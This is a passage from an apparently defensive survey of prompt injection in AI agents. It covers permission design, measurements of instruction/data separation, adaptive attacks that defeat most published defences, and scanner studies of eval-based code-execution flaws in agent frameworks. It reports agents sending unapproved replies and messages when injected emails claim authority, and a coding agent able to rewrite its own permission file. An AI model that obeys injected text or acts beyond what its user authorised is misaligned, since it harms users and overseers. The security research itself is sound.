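Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem in which one user, Doe, wanted to share a file with another, Smith. Doe's program had to know which name in the system belonged to Smith, and they concluded that Doe must learn it by some trustworthy route outside the computer. Smith could even shout it down the hall. For the new supplier, the equivalent is a phone call to a number the company already trusts. This is slower than letting the agent read the PDF, and it removes part of the reason for having an agent.

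### Weaker, temporary and narrower grants

One way capability designers limit the damage a misled holder can do is attenuation, which lets the holder pass on a weaker version of a capability but never a stronger one. For example, the bookkeeper's right to pay O'Brien could become a right to make one payment of up to 900 euros. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to chains of delegation by limiting an agent to the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. It cites macaroons, web credentials that let a holder add restrictions but not remove them, as the closest earlier design.

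The same paper argues that this limit structurally rules out confused deputies, but that claim is too strong for the invoice agent. If the bookkeeper and the agent may both pay any supplier, the permissions they share still cover every supplier. Whoever wrote the PDF is not part of the chain, so their lack of authority doesn't reduce those permissions. Attenuation helps only if someone narrows the grant before the agent reads the invoice.

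An owner can also revoke a grant. Saltzer and Schroeder listed revocation as a weakness of simple capability systems, because the owner had no way to disable a copy that a recipient had stored elsewhere. Miller and colleagues describe a solution from 1974. The owner keeps the capability and gives the recipient a forwarder, which passes requests on to the resource until the owner switches it off. Switching it off disables every copy of the forwarder, including those the recipient gave to others. The company could use this to end the agent's access to O'Brien's account when the task finishes, but not to recover money already sent.

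On a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter praised the paper by Miller and colleagues but complained that they answered objections by adding extensions to the capability model (quoted in Frantz, 2015). The complaint is weak for revocation, because the forwarder was almost thirty years old when the paper appeared and several systems had already implemented it. Gutmann (2015) objected in the same discussion that theoretical solutions may not work in practice.

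The pioneers also disagreed about how to use capabilities in practice. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it most effective to confine freely copied capabilities to the lowest layer of a system, with access lists above them. Hardy wrote that capabilities must be the foundation, and that systems built on them were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists. His article gives no measurements, and he was senior architect at the company behind one such system, KeyKOS. Mainstream operating systems still decide most file access by user account, so an agent that runs under someone's account normally starts with ambient authority.

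The most direct remedy for the invoice agent is a separate grant of permissions for each task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs access to nothing in the user's account except that issue and its comment box. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's purpose is unknown until the user types a request.

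Some software or person then has to translate the request into permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a language model given this job may get it wrong, and describes checking the result against the user's intentions as an open problem. The right permissions can also change during the work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent summarising issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue and reasonably decide to read both. Limiting the grant to issue 745 would block that useful step, but expanding it whenever a page mentions another issue would let the page's author decide what the agent can read.

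## Whether a language model can keep instructions and data apart

Narrow permissions limit the damage a misled agent can do. If a model always treated invoices as data, no supplier could use one to give it orders, and the company would depend less on getting the permissions right. Researchers have tried to measure how reliably models separate instructions from data, to train or build models that do so more reliably, and to prove that no model can do so perfectly.

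### No parser, only the next token

In his December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current language models cannot keep instructions and data apart. A database engine separates them when it runs a parameterised query, but a language model has no such step. It predicts the next token from the text so far, and it processes the developer's rules and a supplier's invoice in the same way. Developers can mark the data or train the model to give instructions priority, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two.

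This is why he calls models "inherently confusable". Tymshare's programmers could have repaired their compiler, but he thinks nobody can repair a model the same way, so he advises developers to use ordinary software around the model to make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the invoice agent could not make payments while it read O'Brien's PDF.

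No parser separates instructions from data, so nothing guarantees that a model will keep them apart. But the model's input includes the tokens that mark where an invoice begins and ends, so a model could learn to ignore instructions between them. How often models still follow those instructions has to be measured.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model as a function g with one input for instructions and another for data. The function returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. They take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short request unrelated to the task. The separation score compares what the model does when the probe is in the data with what it does when the probe is among the instructions:

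sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much two distributions differ, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero, because moving the probe between them would change nothing. However, any difference raises the score, so a model that followed instructions only when they appeared in the data would also score well.

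The version they use in experiments avoids this problem. In one test item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" almost never appears in the output unless the model has answered the probe. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are among the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. It has kept instructions and data apart in 20 of 80 cases, so its separation score is 25%. Its utility score, the share of probes it answers when it should, is 80%.

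On 9,160 items, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% for separation. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. Zverev and colleagues suggest that larger models do worse because they can carry out both requests at once. Wording the prompt more carefully raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although it still answered hundreds of probes it should only have processed. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, raised the average score of the seven other models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama-2 answered 83.3% of legitimate probes before fine-tuning and 16.5% after.

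These models are now old. The test also put the data in the user's message, where developers normally train models to follow requests, so the results probably understate how well the models could handle a clearly marked document. There was no attacker, so the test measures ordinary confusion. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies the same kind of mistake in messier inputs, where harmless to-do notes, formatting hints and system traces distract the model. It reports an inverse scaling law, in which larger models are less robust to these distractions.

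### Attempts to build the boundary into the model

The simplest defence is to mark the data. Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, uses special markers to distinguish outside text from the developer's and explains the difference in the prompt. The markers are also text, so the defence depends on the model following that explanation.

*StruQ* (2024) uses an ordinary software front end to put the prompt and the data in separate parts of a "structured query", and also trains a model to follow only instructions in the prompt part. The name and layout resemble those of parameterised queries, but the separation is less strict, because a database can't parse a bound value as SQL, while a StruQ model has only learned from examples not to obey the data.

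*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares existing models to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with the full access to the machine normally reserved for the operating system's core. It proposes training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict, and uses artificial conflicts to train GPT-3.5 on a three-level hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily.

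A hierarchy also makes a labelling mistake more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once a framework gives text a privileged label, the model's training makes that text more influential. If the framework inserted the invoice agent's weekly summary as a system message, a supplier's sentence that remained in the summary would gain the same weight as the developer's rules.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's architecture instead. Every token enters a model as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Normally the word "pay" has the same embedding in the developer's rules and in an invoice. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and changing each (a, b) to (−b, a). Software decides which tokens to rotate based on where they came from, so no wording in a document can undo the rotation.

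The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, without examples of attacks. Compared with versions that used only markers and prompts, ASIDE raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in usefulness. On one set of indirect prompt injections, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set it fell only from 45% to 36%, and for one model it rose. When the researchers gave the injected text unrotated embeddings, attacks succeeded almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement.

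A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of an ASIDE model told instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the start of processing. The ASIDE models still followed some injected instructions. Information about where text came from can therefore be perfectly available inside a model without fully controlling what the model does. The tests covered single exchanges, and a long agent session may be harder because data from one step shapes the next.

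### How models infer who is speaking

Most current models have role tags instead of rotated embeddings. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how much those tags affect the way a model represents a conversation internally. They built role probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so only the tags could account for any difference in the activations.

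They then took 200 real conversations and labelled the users' messages as tool output. In four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool, so the way the text was written outweighed its label. The later a token appeared, the less the models represented it as system text, and inserting system tags did not reverse this. That may explain why long system prompts lose priority.

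This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the request stayed the same while the text around it varied. The success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least resemblance to user text to 70% where they measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models that resist known attacks have mostly memorised what those attacks look like.

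Tests on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters cannot support so broad a conclusion, and larger models may represent roles differently. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes to two other models and obtained scores from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only a partial check, because the paper measured resemblance to system text instead of user text and describes its work as exploratory. The comparison with ASIDE suggests that tags are weak partly because they mark the edges of a passage, whereas ASIDE's rotation alters every token in it.

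### What adaptive attackers did to twelve defences

Most defences look good when researchers test them with a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. They tested twelve defences with automated methods and recruited more than 500 people for a competition. Two of the twelve, which address only users who try to get harmful content from a chatbot, failed in at least 96% of cases. The results for most of the others were:

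| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to answer structured queries | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
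| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

On the fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The StruQ paper had reported security against a wide class of human-written attacks, including adaptive ones, but only an improvement against optimisation-based attacks. The remaining defence, Data Sentinel, is a detector, and its failure was measured differently. Attackers made the model perform their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy.

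The percentages reflect attackers with ample computing power and repeated attempts, so they don't mean that 95% of malicious invoices would work. The defences were also tested on different benchmarks, so the rows don't form a ranking. On a selected subset of tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

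Neither ASIDE nor OpenAI's instruction hierarchy was among the twelve. ASIDE's published results come from tests against fixed attacks, the same kind of evidence that made Spotlighting look strong, so ASIDE's resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* predicts that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data, but presents this as a conjecture.

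### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, aim to prove something close to that conjecture. They define a security property called Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires a model to make the same control decisions for any two pieces of outside text that have the same meaning, however they are worded or encoded. Control decisions are choices such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory.

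The proof starts from the fact that the word "the" has the same embedding in the developer's rules and in an invoice, so the embedding alone can't show where the word came from. With three tokenisers, 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens found in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages.

The next step calculates how well anyone could identify the source of a representation, meaning the numbers that stand for a token at some point inside the model. Suppose trusted and untrusted representations are equally common. The best possible guesser picks whichever source is likelier for each one, and goes wrong only where the two distributions overlap. The lowest achievable error is

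P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the overlap is 0.02 and the error is 1%. Identical distributions give 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The formula is a standard result in statistics. Even when the error is only 1%, an attacker can look for the cases that fall within it. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about a security check that is right 99% of the time.

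The third step concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different positions in its input. To compute its next action, the model takes a weighted sum over earlier positions, including those in the invoice. The model must give the invoice some weight to read it, and any weight above zero makes the invoice part of the calculation.

Finally, the same message can take an unlimited number of forms, and training covers only finitely many, so good behaviour on those forms doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude from these steps that nothing operating solely inside such a model can guarantee perfect Semantic-Faithful Control.

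The weakest part of the proof is its claim that the model's representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap. Raw embeddings do overlap because both kinds of text share a vocabulary, but a model doesn't need to identify the source of a word like "the" from that word alone. Its decisions depend on contextual states, which also reflect a token's position and neighbours. The proof assumes that these states overlap too. If they don't, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1 and the error in telling them apart is zero.

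Pant and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a model with fully separated states could not process outside text in the same space as instructions. ASIDE's models remained useful even though their data and instruction tokens were perfectly separable, which counts against this argument. Pant and colleagues also measured the maximum mean discrepancy between the states of one Llama model, which rose from 0.61 at the first layer measured to 0.91 and then fell to 0.76 near the output. But this statistic can be small for two distributions that lie close together without overlapping, so it cannot establish that TV is below 1.

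The last step of the proof also does not establish that the required equality fails. Training a model on 10,000 versions of a message does not guarantee a correct response to the next version, but the model may still respond correctly. The argument shows only that finite training provides no guarantee.

Semantic-Faithful Control is also an odd standard for prompt injection, because it rules out only sensitivity to wording. A model that paid whatever account an invoice listed, regardless of how the supplier phrased the demand, would satisfy it despite being easy to fool.

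In their own experiment, Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small models, and neither model carried out the injected instructions. The attacks changed the length and wording of the replies, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not violate their property. They rely on earlier research for cases in which meaningless added text turned refusals into compliance.

The theorem explicitly does not apply to several designs. One is typed attention, which blocks outside text from positions that control the model's decisions. Another processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders. A third leaves decisions about tools to a policy engine outside the model, as the invoice agent does when its payment tool checks the account on file. Pant and colleagues also treat ASIDE as the kind of architectural separation their theorem calls for. Some attacks still succeed against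 ASIDE, so a design can fall outside the theorem and still be insecure.

### Whether perfect separation is the right target

Agents still have to follow some instructions in their data, such as those in a service's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem to a web browser that loads scripts from other sites while a page is open. Browsers restrict which sources may supply scripts and what each script can reach. By analogy, whether an agent should adopt a new instruction depends on who wrote it and how much it changes the task. Agents usually lack reliable information about who wrote an instruction and firm limits on how much it can change the task.

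Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) extend this objection in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. That statement isn't an instruction, so separating instructions from data does not help. The agent needs to know whether the statement is true. They propose judging an agent's actions by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which an action is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sent the request, who receives the result, whose interests are involved, what kind of information or action the request concerns, and what authority it rests on.

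One test compared an ordinary Llama model with SecAlign (MetaSecAlign in the table), a Llama model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The user asked an email assistant only for a summary, but an email claimed that the assistant already had permission to send a reply. The ordinary model wrongly sent a reply in 54.0% of cases, and SecAlign did so in 88.2%. When the user had authorised replies, both models sent them more than 97% of the time. SecAlign's training had not taught it to check what its user had permitted. The test covered only one pair of models and used emails written by another model, so it doesn't show that all such training backfires.

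Stating the agent's limits clearly helped in a test without an attacker. A colleague's email asked the agent to do an authorised internal task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

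Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer a proof that some errors are unavoidable. Suppose O'Brien emails the company about a new bank account, and on another day a fraudster sends an email that is identical in every respect the agent can check. The agent has the same information both times, so it must update the account with the same probability p. It therefore carries out the fraudulent request with probability p and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p. Better training can only change p, which lowers one error rate by raising the other. At p = 0.1, for example, the agent would stop nine frauds in ten but also refuse nine genuine changes in ten.

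The proof does not show that such indistinguishable cases always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. If it can call O'Brien on a number already on file, it can tell the two emails apart.

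## What surveys of framework source code find

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in an invoice, so the harm depends on what the surrounding software does with the model's output. The source code of many agent frameworks is public, and since 2024 researchers have built tools that search it for places where outside text can reach a sink, an operation that is unsafe to run on untrusted input.

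### Following a value through a function

Most of these tools use some form of taint analysis, which follows a value from the point where it enters a program to the operations it can affect. The faulty supplier lookup makes a short example:

```python
@tool
def find_supplier(name):
    test = "s.name == '" + name + "'"
    query = "[s for s in suppliers if " + test + "]"
    return eval(query)
```

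The analyser first marks the sources, which are the places where outside text comes in. The first line lets the model call this function, so the analyser marks `name` as tainted. The third line joins `name` to fixed text and stores the result in `test`, so `test` becomes tainted too, and the fourth line spreads the taint to `query`. The fifth line passes `query` to eval, which is a sink, so the analyser reports a path from the model's argument to code execution. This is a form of static analysis because the analyser doesn't run the function.

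If the programmer set `name` to "Murphy" before the third line, the model's value would no longer reach eval. If the programmer instead made the function stop unless `name` was on a list of known suppliers, the value would still reach eval, but only after passing a guard. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) describes the same three cases for a tool that runs shell commands. The sink is identical in all three, so finding it isn't enough to identify the dangerous version of the tool.

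An analyser can't assume that a guard is adequate either. Checking names against a list of known suppliers keeps out strangers' code but doesn't fix the underlying fault. O'Brien is on the list, so the name passes the check, but its apostrophe still breaks the expression.

### From call chains to running agents

These surveys start from LLMSmith, a tool that Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) used on 11 frameworks in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. LLMSmith looks for call chains, which are sequences of function calls that end by running code. In LangChain, for example, a function that creates an agent for analysing tables loads a Python tool, which passes code to exec, a function similar to eval.

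LLMSmith extracted 51 such chains in about 20 seconds, and 13.7% of them were false positives. The researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 received CVE numbers, the identifiers used in a public register of known vulnerabilities.

Many of these frameworks ran model-written code on purpose. To answer a math question, for example, a framework had the model write a program and then ran it. The mistake was running these programs without enough checks or isolation. Liu and colleagues caution that conventional sandboxes can be too bulky for small applications and that strict ones can break a framework's features, which may explain why developers left sandboxes out.

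The researchers also collected 51 applications that appeared to use the vulnerable functions, and attacked 17 of them successfully. Sixteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection, which shows that a framework's flaw can carry over into products built on it. The researchers chose the applications for their likely exposure, so the one-third success rate can't be generalized to all such applications. The other 34 were not necessarily safe, since an attack could fail because of process isolation, blocked network access or a model that happened to respond differently.

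A call chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that a harmful value can reach the end of the chain intact. Call chains are also harder to identify in Python, because the function to be called can be determined while the program is running. An analyser may therefore miss real chains and report others that never occur.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, dealt with this by running the agents. Their tool, AgentFuzz, finds call chains and then tries many automatically generated prompts (fuzzing), adjusting them according to how close each run comes to the sink. It reports a vulnerability only if a run triggers one. AgentFuzz tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of them, with no false positives. Twenty-three of the vulnerabilities have CVE numbers.

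Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz's precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 33 times LLMSmith's. That implies a precision of about 3% for LLMSmith on these agents, whereas LLMSmith's own study implies about 86%. Much of the difference probably comes from the software each study sampled. In a framework built to run model-written code, a call chain that ends in exec is often the flaw itself, but a complete application can contain many such chains that no outsider can exploit.

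Fuzzing works only on programs that the tester can install and start. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues returned to static analysis to search far more code, but treated the model's output as the source of taint. Their tool recognises the standard interfaces of 49 model providers, 48 interfaces from other libraries and 236 sink functions. It also uses a language model to find custom code that wraps a model call and to discard doubtful reports, such as those where the prompt is fixed text that users can't influence.

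In a test on 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith found 17, and AgentFuzz, despite its perfect precision, found 7. LLMSmith and AgentFuzz did badly partly because they could not build a working test environment for many of the programs.

TaintP2X then searched 4,772 GitHub repositories and reported 101 paths in 75 of them. Of these, 74 led to running code or commands, 15 to files, 9 to network requests that an attacker could redirect, 2 to email and 1 to SQL. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. The unconfirmed reports have weaker support, but they may still be correct, since maintainers of small projects may never reply.

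### Scanners with rules for agents

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that developers can run before they release an agent. The scanner gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 in a tool (a function the model can call) and 0.55 in an ordinary function. If it recognises a guard, it multiplies the score by 0.20. It leaves findings below 0.30 out of its report, so it would omit a guarded finding in a tool, which would score 0.18 without other adjustments.

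Parameterised queries reasonably count as guards. Type checks also count, although they would not protect the supplier lookup, because it evaluates strings.

The researchers tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws with no false alarms. Only 19 of the 42 flaws involved injection or code execution, and Agent Audit found all of those. The rest included exposed passwords and unsafe settings for connecting to outside tools. The benchmark is small and comes from the same researchers as the scanner, so the score may not carry over to other code. Agent Audit tracks values only within a single function. If the supplier lookup passed `query` to a helper function that called `eval`, the scanner could not trace that call back to the model's argument.

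A June 2026 audit shows how much performance can drop outside a benchmark. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers with access to their files, browser, shell and stored passwords. They collected 446 published OpenClaw security advisories for which they could recover the vulnerable code. They wrote detection rules from the 229 published before April 2026 and kept the other 217 for testing.

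With their standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the 217 test cases and CodeQL, another widely used scanner, detected 13.8%. Adding the new rules raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. Results on the earlier advisories were similar, which suggests that the rules were not simply fitted to old cases. The scoring was lenient, though, because any finding in a file that the repair later changed counted as a detection.

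The researchers next scanned OpenClaw's current code, which had 16,433 files. Semgrep produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL 3,756. The researchers read 25 findings from each tool, and only 3 in each sample matched the fault that the rule was supposed to detect, for a combined precision of 12%. Even a correct match did not prove that anyone could exploit the code.

Many of the rules are based on whether a variable's name suggests that an outsider controls it, so they flag values that the computer's owner set. They also miss guards that programmers have moved into separate modules. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, while the broadest rules produced most of the false positives. A developer could use the narrow rules routinely, but someone using the full set would read about eight findings for each correct one.

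Some flaws have no distinctive code pattern for a scanner's rule to match. Code that checks a value against a blocklist looks the same whether the list is complete or has a dangerous gap. Even with the new rules, the scanners detected at most half of the 16 advisories about incomplete blocklists. A missing check on who owns a file or conversation is also hard to detect, because the scanner has no information about who should have access.

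The advisories also indicate what goes wrong most often in OpenClaw. Of the 446, 77 involved authorisation bypass, in which someone gets past a check on what they may do, and 30 involved command injection, in which text becomes a shell command.

### Why the trail goes cold at the model

In the supplier lookup, an analyser can trace a value from one assignment to the next. A call to a language model is much harder to trace. The invoice agent's code sends the model a prompt and gets text back, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt supplied the account number in the reply. The model might copy a line of O'Brien's PDF exactly, or reduce the entire document to the word "overdue".

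The analyser needs a rule for whether model output is tainted. Treating all output as safe misses every path from an invoice through the model to a tool, while treating it all as tainted finds those paths but also flags replies that the invoice barely influenced. TaintP2X treats output as tainted and then removes cases where outsiders cannot affect the prompt. This helps with fixed prompts, but less with most agents, which are useful because their prompts contain outside text.

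The model's choice of tool is just as hard to trace. No line of the invoice agent's code specifies when to call the payment tool, because the model decides that at run time. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) handle this by building a graph of the tools, prompts, memory and other agents that a developer has connected to each agent. Their analyser, AgentFlow, assumes an agent may call any tool attached to it. It also links agents that share saved state, since one may write a value that another reads. Both choices deliberately include paths that the model might never take.

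AgentFlow examined 5,399 Python projects and reported 4,357 risky paths in 238 of them (4.4%). Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false positives, the path was real but AgentFlow had overestimated how dangerous the tool was. For example, some tools could only read from a database, and others were calculators that accepted a restricted set of operations. The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found that AgentFlow had missed a problem in nine.

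The most common risk AgentFlow reported was sending something to an outside party, which affected 129 projects, while running commands or code affected 41. TaintP2X mostly reported paths to code and commands. The two studies used different samples and different lists of sinks, so they can't settle which risk is more common. For example, an analyser flags a tool that emails a customer only if its list of sinks includes sending email.

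### Why a sink is not a vulnerability

Cui published the largest count of sinks in October 2026. Sinks are operations that could have effects such as running a command, changing a file or contacting another computer. The study's analyser, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 of them in 67 agent repositories. It traced a dependency, meaning a route by which an agent-facing or outside value might influence the operation, for 9,821 sinks (41%). It found a visible guard for 3,075 (13% of all sinks).

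An operation counted in those figures is a vulnerability only if an attacker can influence it, any guards fail to stop the attack, and the result is something the attacker had no right to do. A coding agent, for example, has to write files and run programs. If the value that reaches one of these operations comes from the agent's owner, who is allowed to run any program on that computer anyway, the operation may be working as intended.

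AgentSecGraph mainly examines code near the operation, so it can also miss defences elsewhere, such as a permission check in another module or a sandbox set up when someone installs the agent. It can miss real dependencies for the same reason. It traced a dependency for 84% of operations that write files but for less than 2% of those that control a browser. Cui warns against treating such gaps as differences in danger, since they partly reflect what the analyser can follow. The number of operations found also depends on the scanner's version. An early study found 531 operations in five of the repositories, and a later version of the scanner found 508 in the same code.

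The study also reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. Guards or limits on their use kept the other 20 from qualifying as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested. The 22 were not a random sample, so they cannot support an estimate of how many of the 23,866 operations are exploitable. They do show that a value can reach a powerful operation, as the analysis predicts, without creating a vulnerability.

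### Eleven attacks sorted by principle

While the surveys start with code and look for possible attacks, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts with eleven published attacks and identifies the security principles each one violated. Two of its five principles are Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege and complete mediation. A third, secure information flow, requires a system to control where information may go, even after a program has permission to read it. A fourth, tamper resistance, prevents attackers from altering the components that enforce security. The fifth requires designers to allow for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

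| Principle | Attacks that the paper's summary lists as violations |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | All eleven |
| Least privilege | Microsoft Copilot, two on Devin, Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix |
| Complete mediation | Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa |
| Tamper resistance | ChatGPT's long-term memory, Amp |
| Allowing for human error | ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix |

The perfect score for information flow is less informative than it looks because the paper applies the principle both when private data leaves a system and when an agent accepts instructions from an unknown source. Almost any prompt injection involves at least one of these, so the category does little to distinguish the attacks or show which fix each one needs.

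Sorting the attacks also takes judgement. The paper's summary and its case descriptions differ for three of them. For Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the summary lists two violations and the description lists four. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which is listed among the paper's affiliations. The collection is useful for studying how agents fail, but it can't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

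The narrower principles help more in choosing repairs. Amp, a coding agent, could edit its own settings file, which included the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking. The paper recommends preventing the agent from changing that file and requiring human approval for any change. A scanner for dangerous operations would detect only a file write, which is a normal part of a coding agent's job. To identify the flaw, it would also need the information that this file controls the agent's permissions.

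## Published cases in which model output was run as code

Developers deliberately wrote many of the eval calls that scanners flag in agent frameworks. A language model returns text, but early frameworks often needed something else, such as the answer to a sum, the average of a spreadsheet column or a Python list. Running the text as Python code produced any of these in one line.

### Why early frameworks evaluated model output

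Language models in early 2023 often got long calculations wrong but could usually write a short program that got them right. LangChain's maths chain relied on this. (A chain is a fixed series of steps that includes a call to a model.) NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes a user asking for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. The chain put the question into a prompt template, the model returned Python code, and the chain ran the code to get the answer.

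Table-analysis agents also run code, because a few lines can sort thousands of rows more reliably than a model can read them. For example, a bookkeeper might ask which supplier charged the most in March.

Developers had less reason to use eval in text parsers, where it added the risk of code execution without providing anything they needed. If a model returns the string `["Murphy", "O'Brien"]`, eval converts it into a Python list, but it would also run any code in the string. Python's `literal_eval` function does the same conversion but accepts only literal values, such as strings, numbers and lists, so it cannot call a function that the model names. A JSON parser is similarly limited.

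LangChain (2023) explains in *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental* that the library began as a highly experimental project and included many features that ran model output as code because they extended what was possible. According to NVIDIA, the developers of the maths chain expected its prompt template to restrict the model to mathematics. But the user's question went into the same prompt and could determine what code the model returned, so anyone who could ask the chain a question could in effect use its Python interpreter.

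Someone reported the problem publicly on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not promptly fixed it. MITRE published *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) on 5 April. NVIDIA reports that LangChain version 0.0.141 stopped the attack its team had found. In July, LangChain moved every component with a CVE into a separate package for experimental code.

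Some later versions of LangChain still evaluated model output, but did so through NumExpr, a library for fast numerical calculation that itself called eval on its input. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) records that this again exposed LangChain to code execution, and that LangChain released a patch in version 0.0.308, with NumExpr as an optional dependency.

NumExpr added its own check in version 2.8.5. According to its *Release Notes*, the check rejected expressions that contained double underscores, colons or semicolons, along with most uses of attributes. The next two versions relaxed the check because it also rejected legitimate input that resembled an attack, including some numbers in scientific notation and variable names used by pandas, a popular data library.

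In October 2023, LangChain added a chain for symbolic mathematics. Fluid Attacks' *Remote command execution In langchain-experimental* traces another code-execution flaw to this chain, which used a function from the SymPy library that also calls eval. A developer who searched only LangChain's own code for eval could miss calls like these.

### A search value in Semantic Kernel

In CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework, the model was only supposed to supply a search term, not code.

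Microsoft demonstrated the flaw with an agent it built to find hotels. The agent kept the hotel records in an in-memory vector store, which holds data in the program's own memory and can search it by meaning. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with Paris as the city. The tool selected the records whose city matched exactly, then ranked them by how closely they fitted the request.

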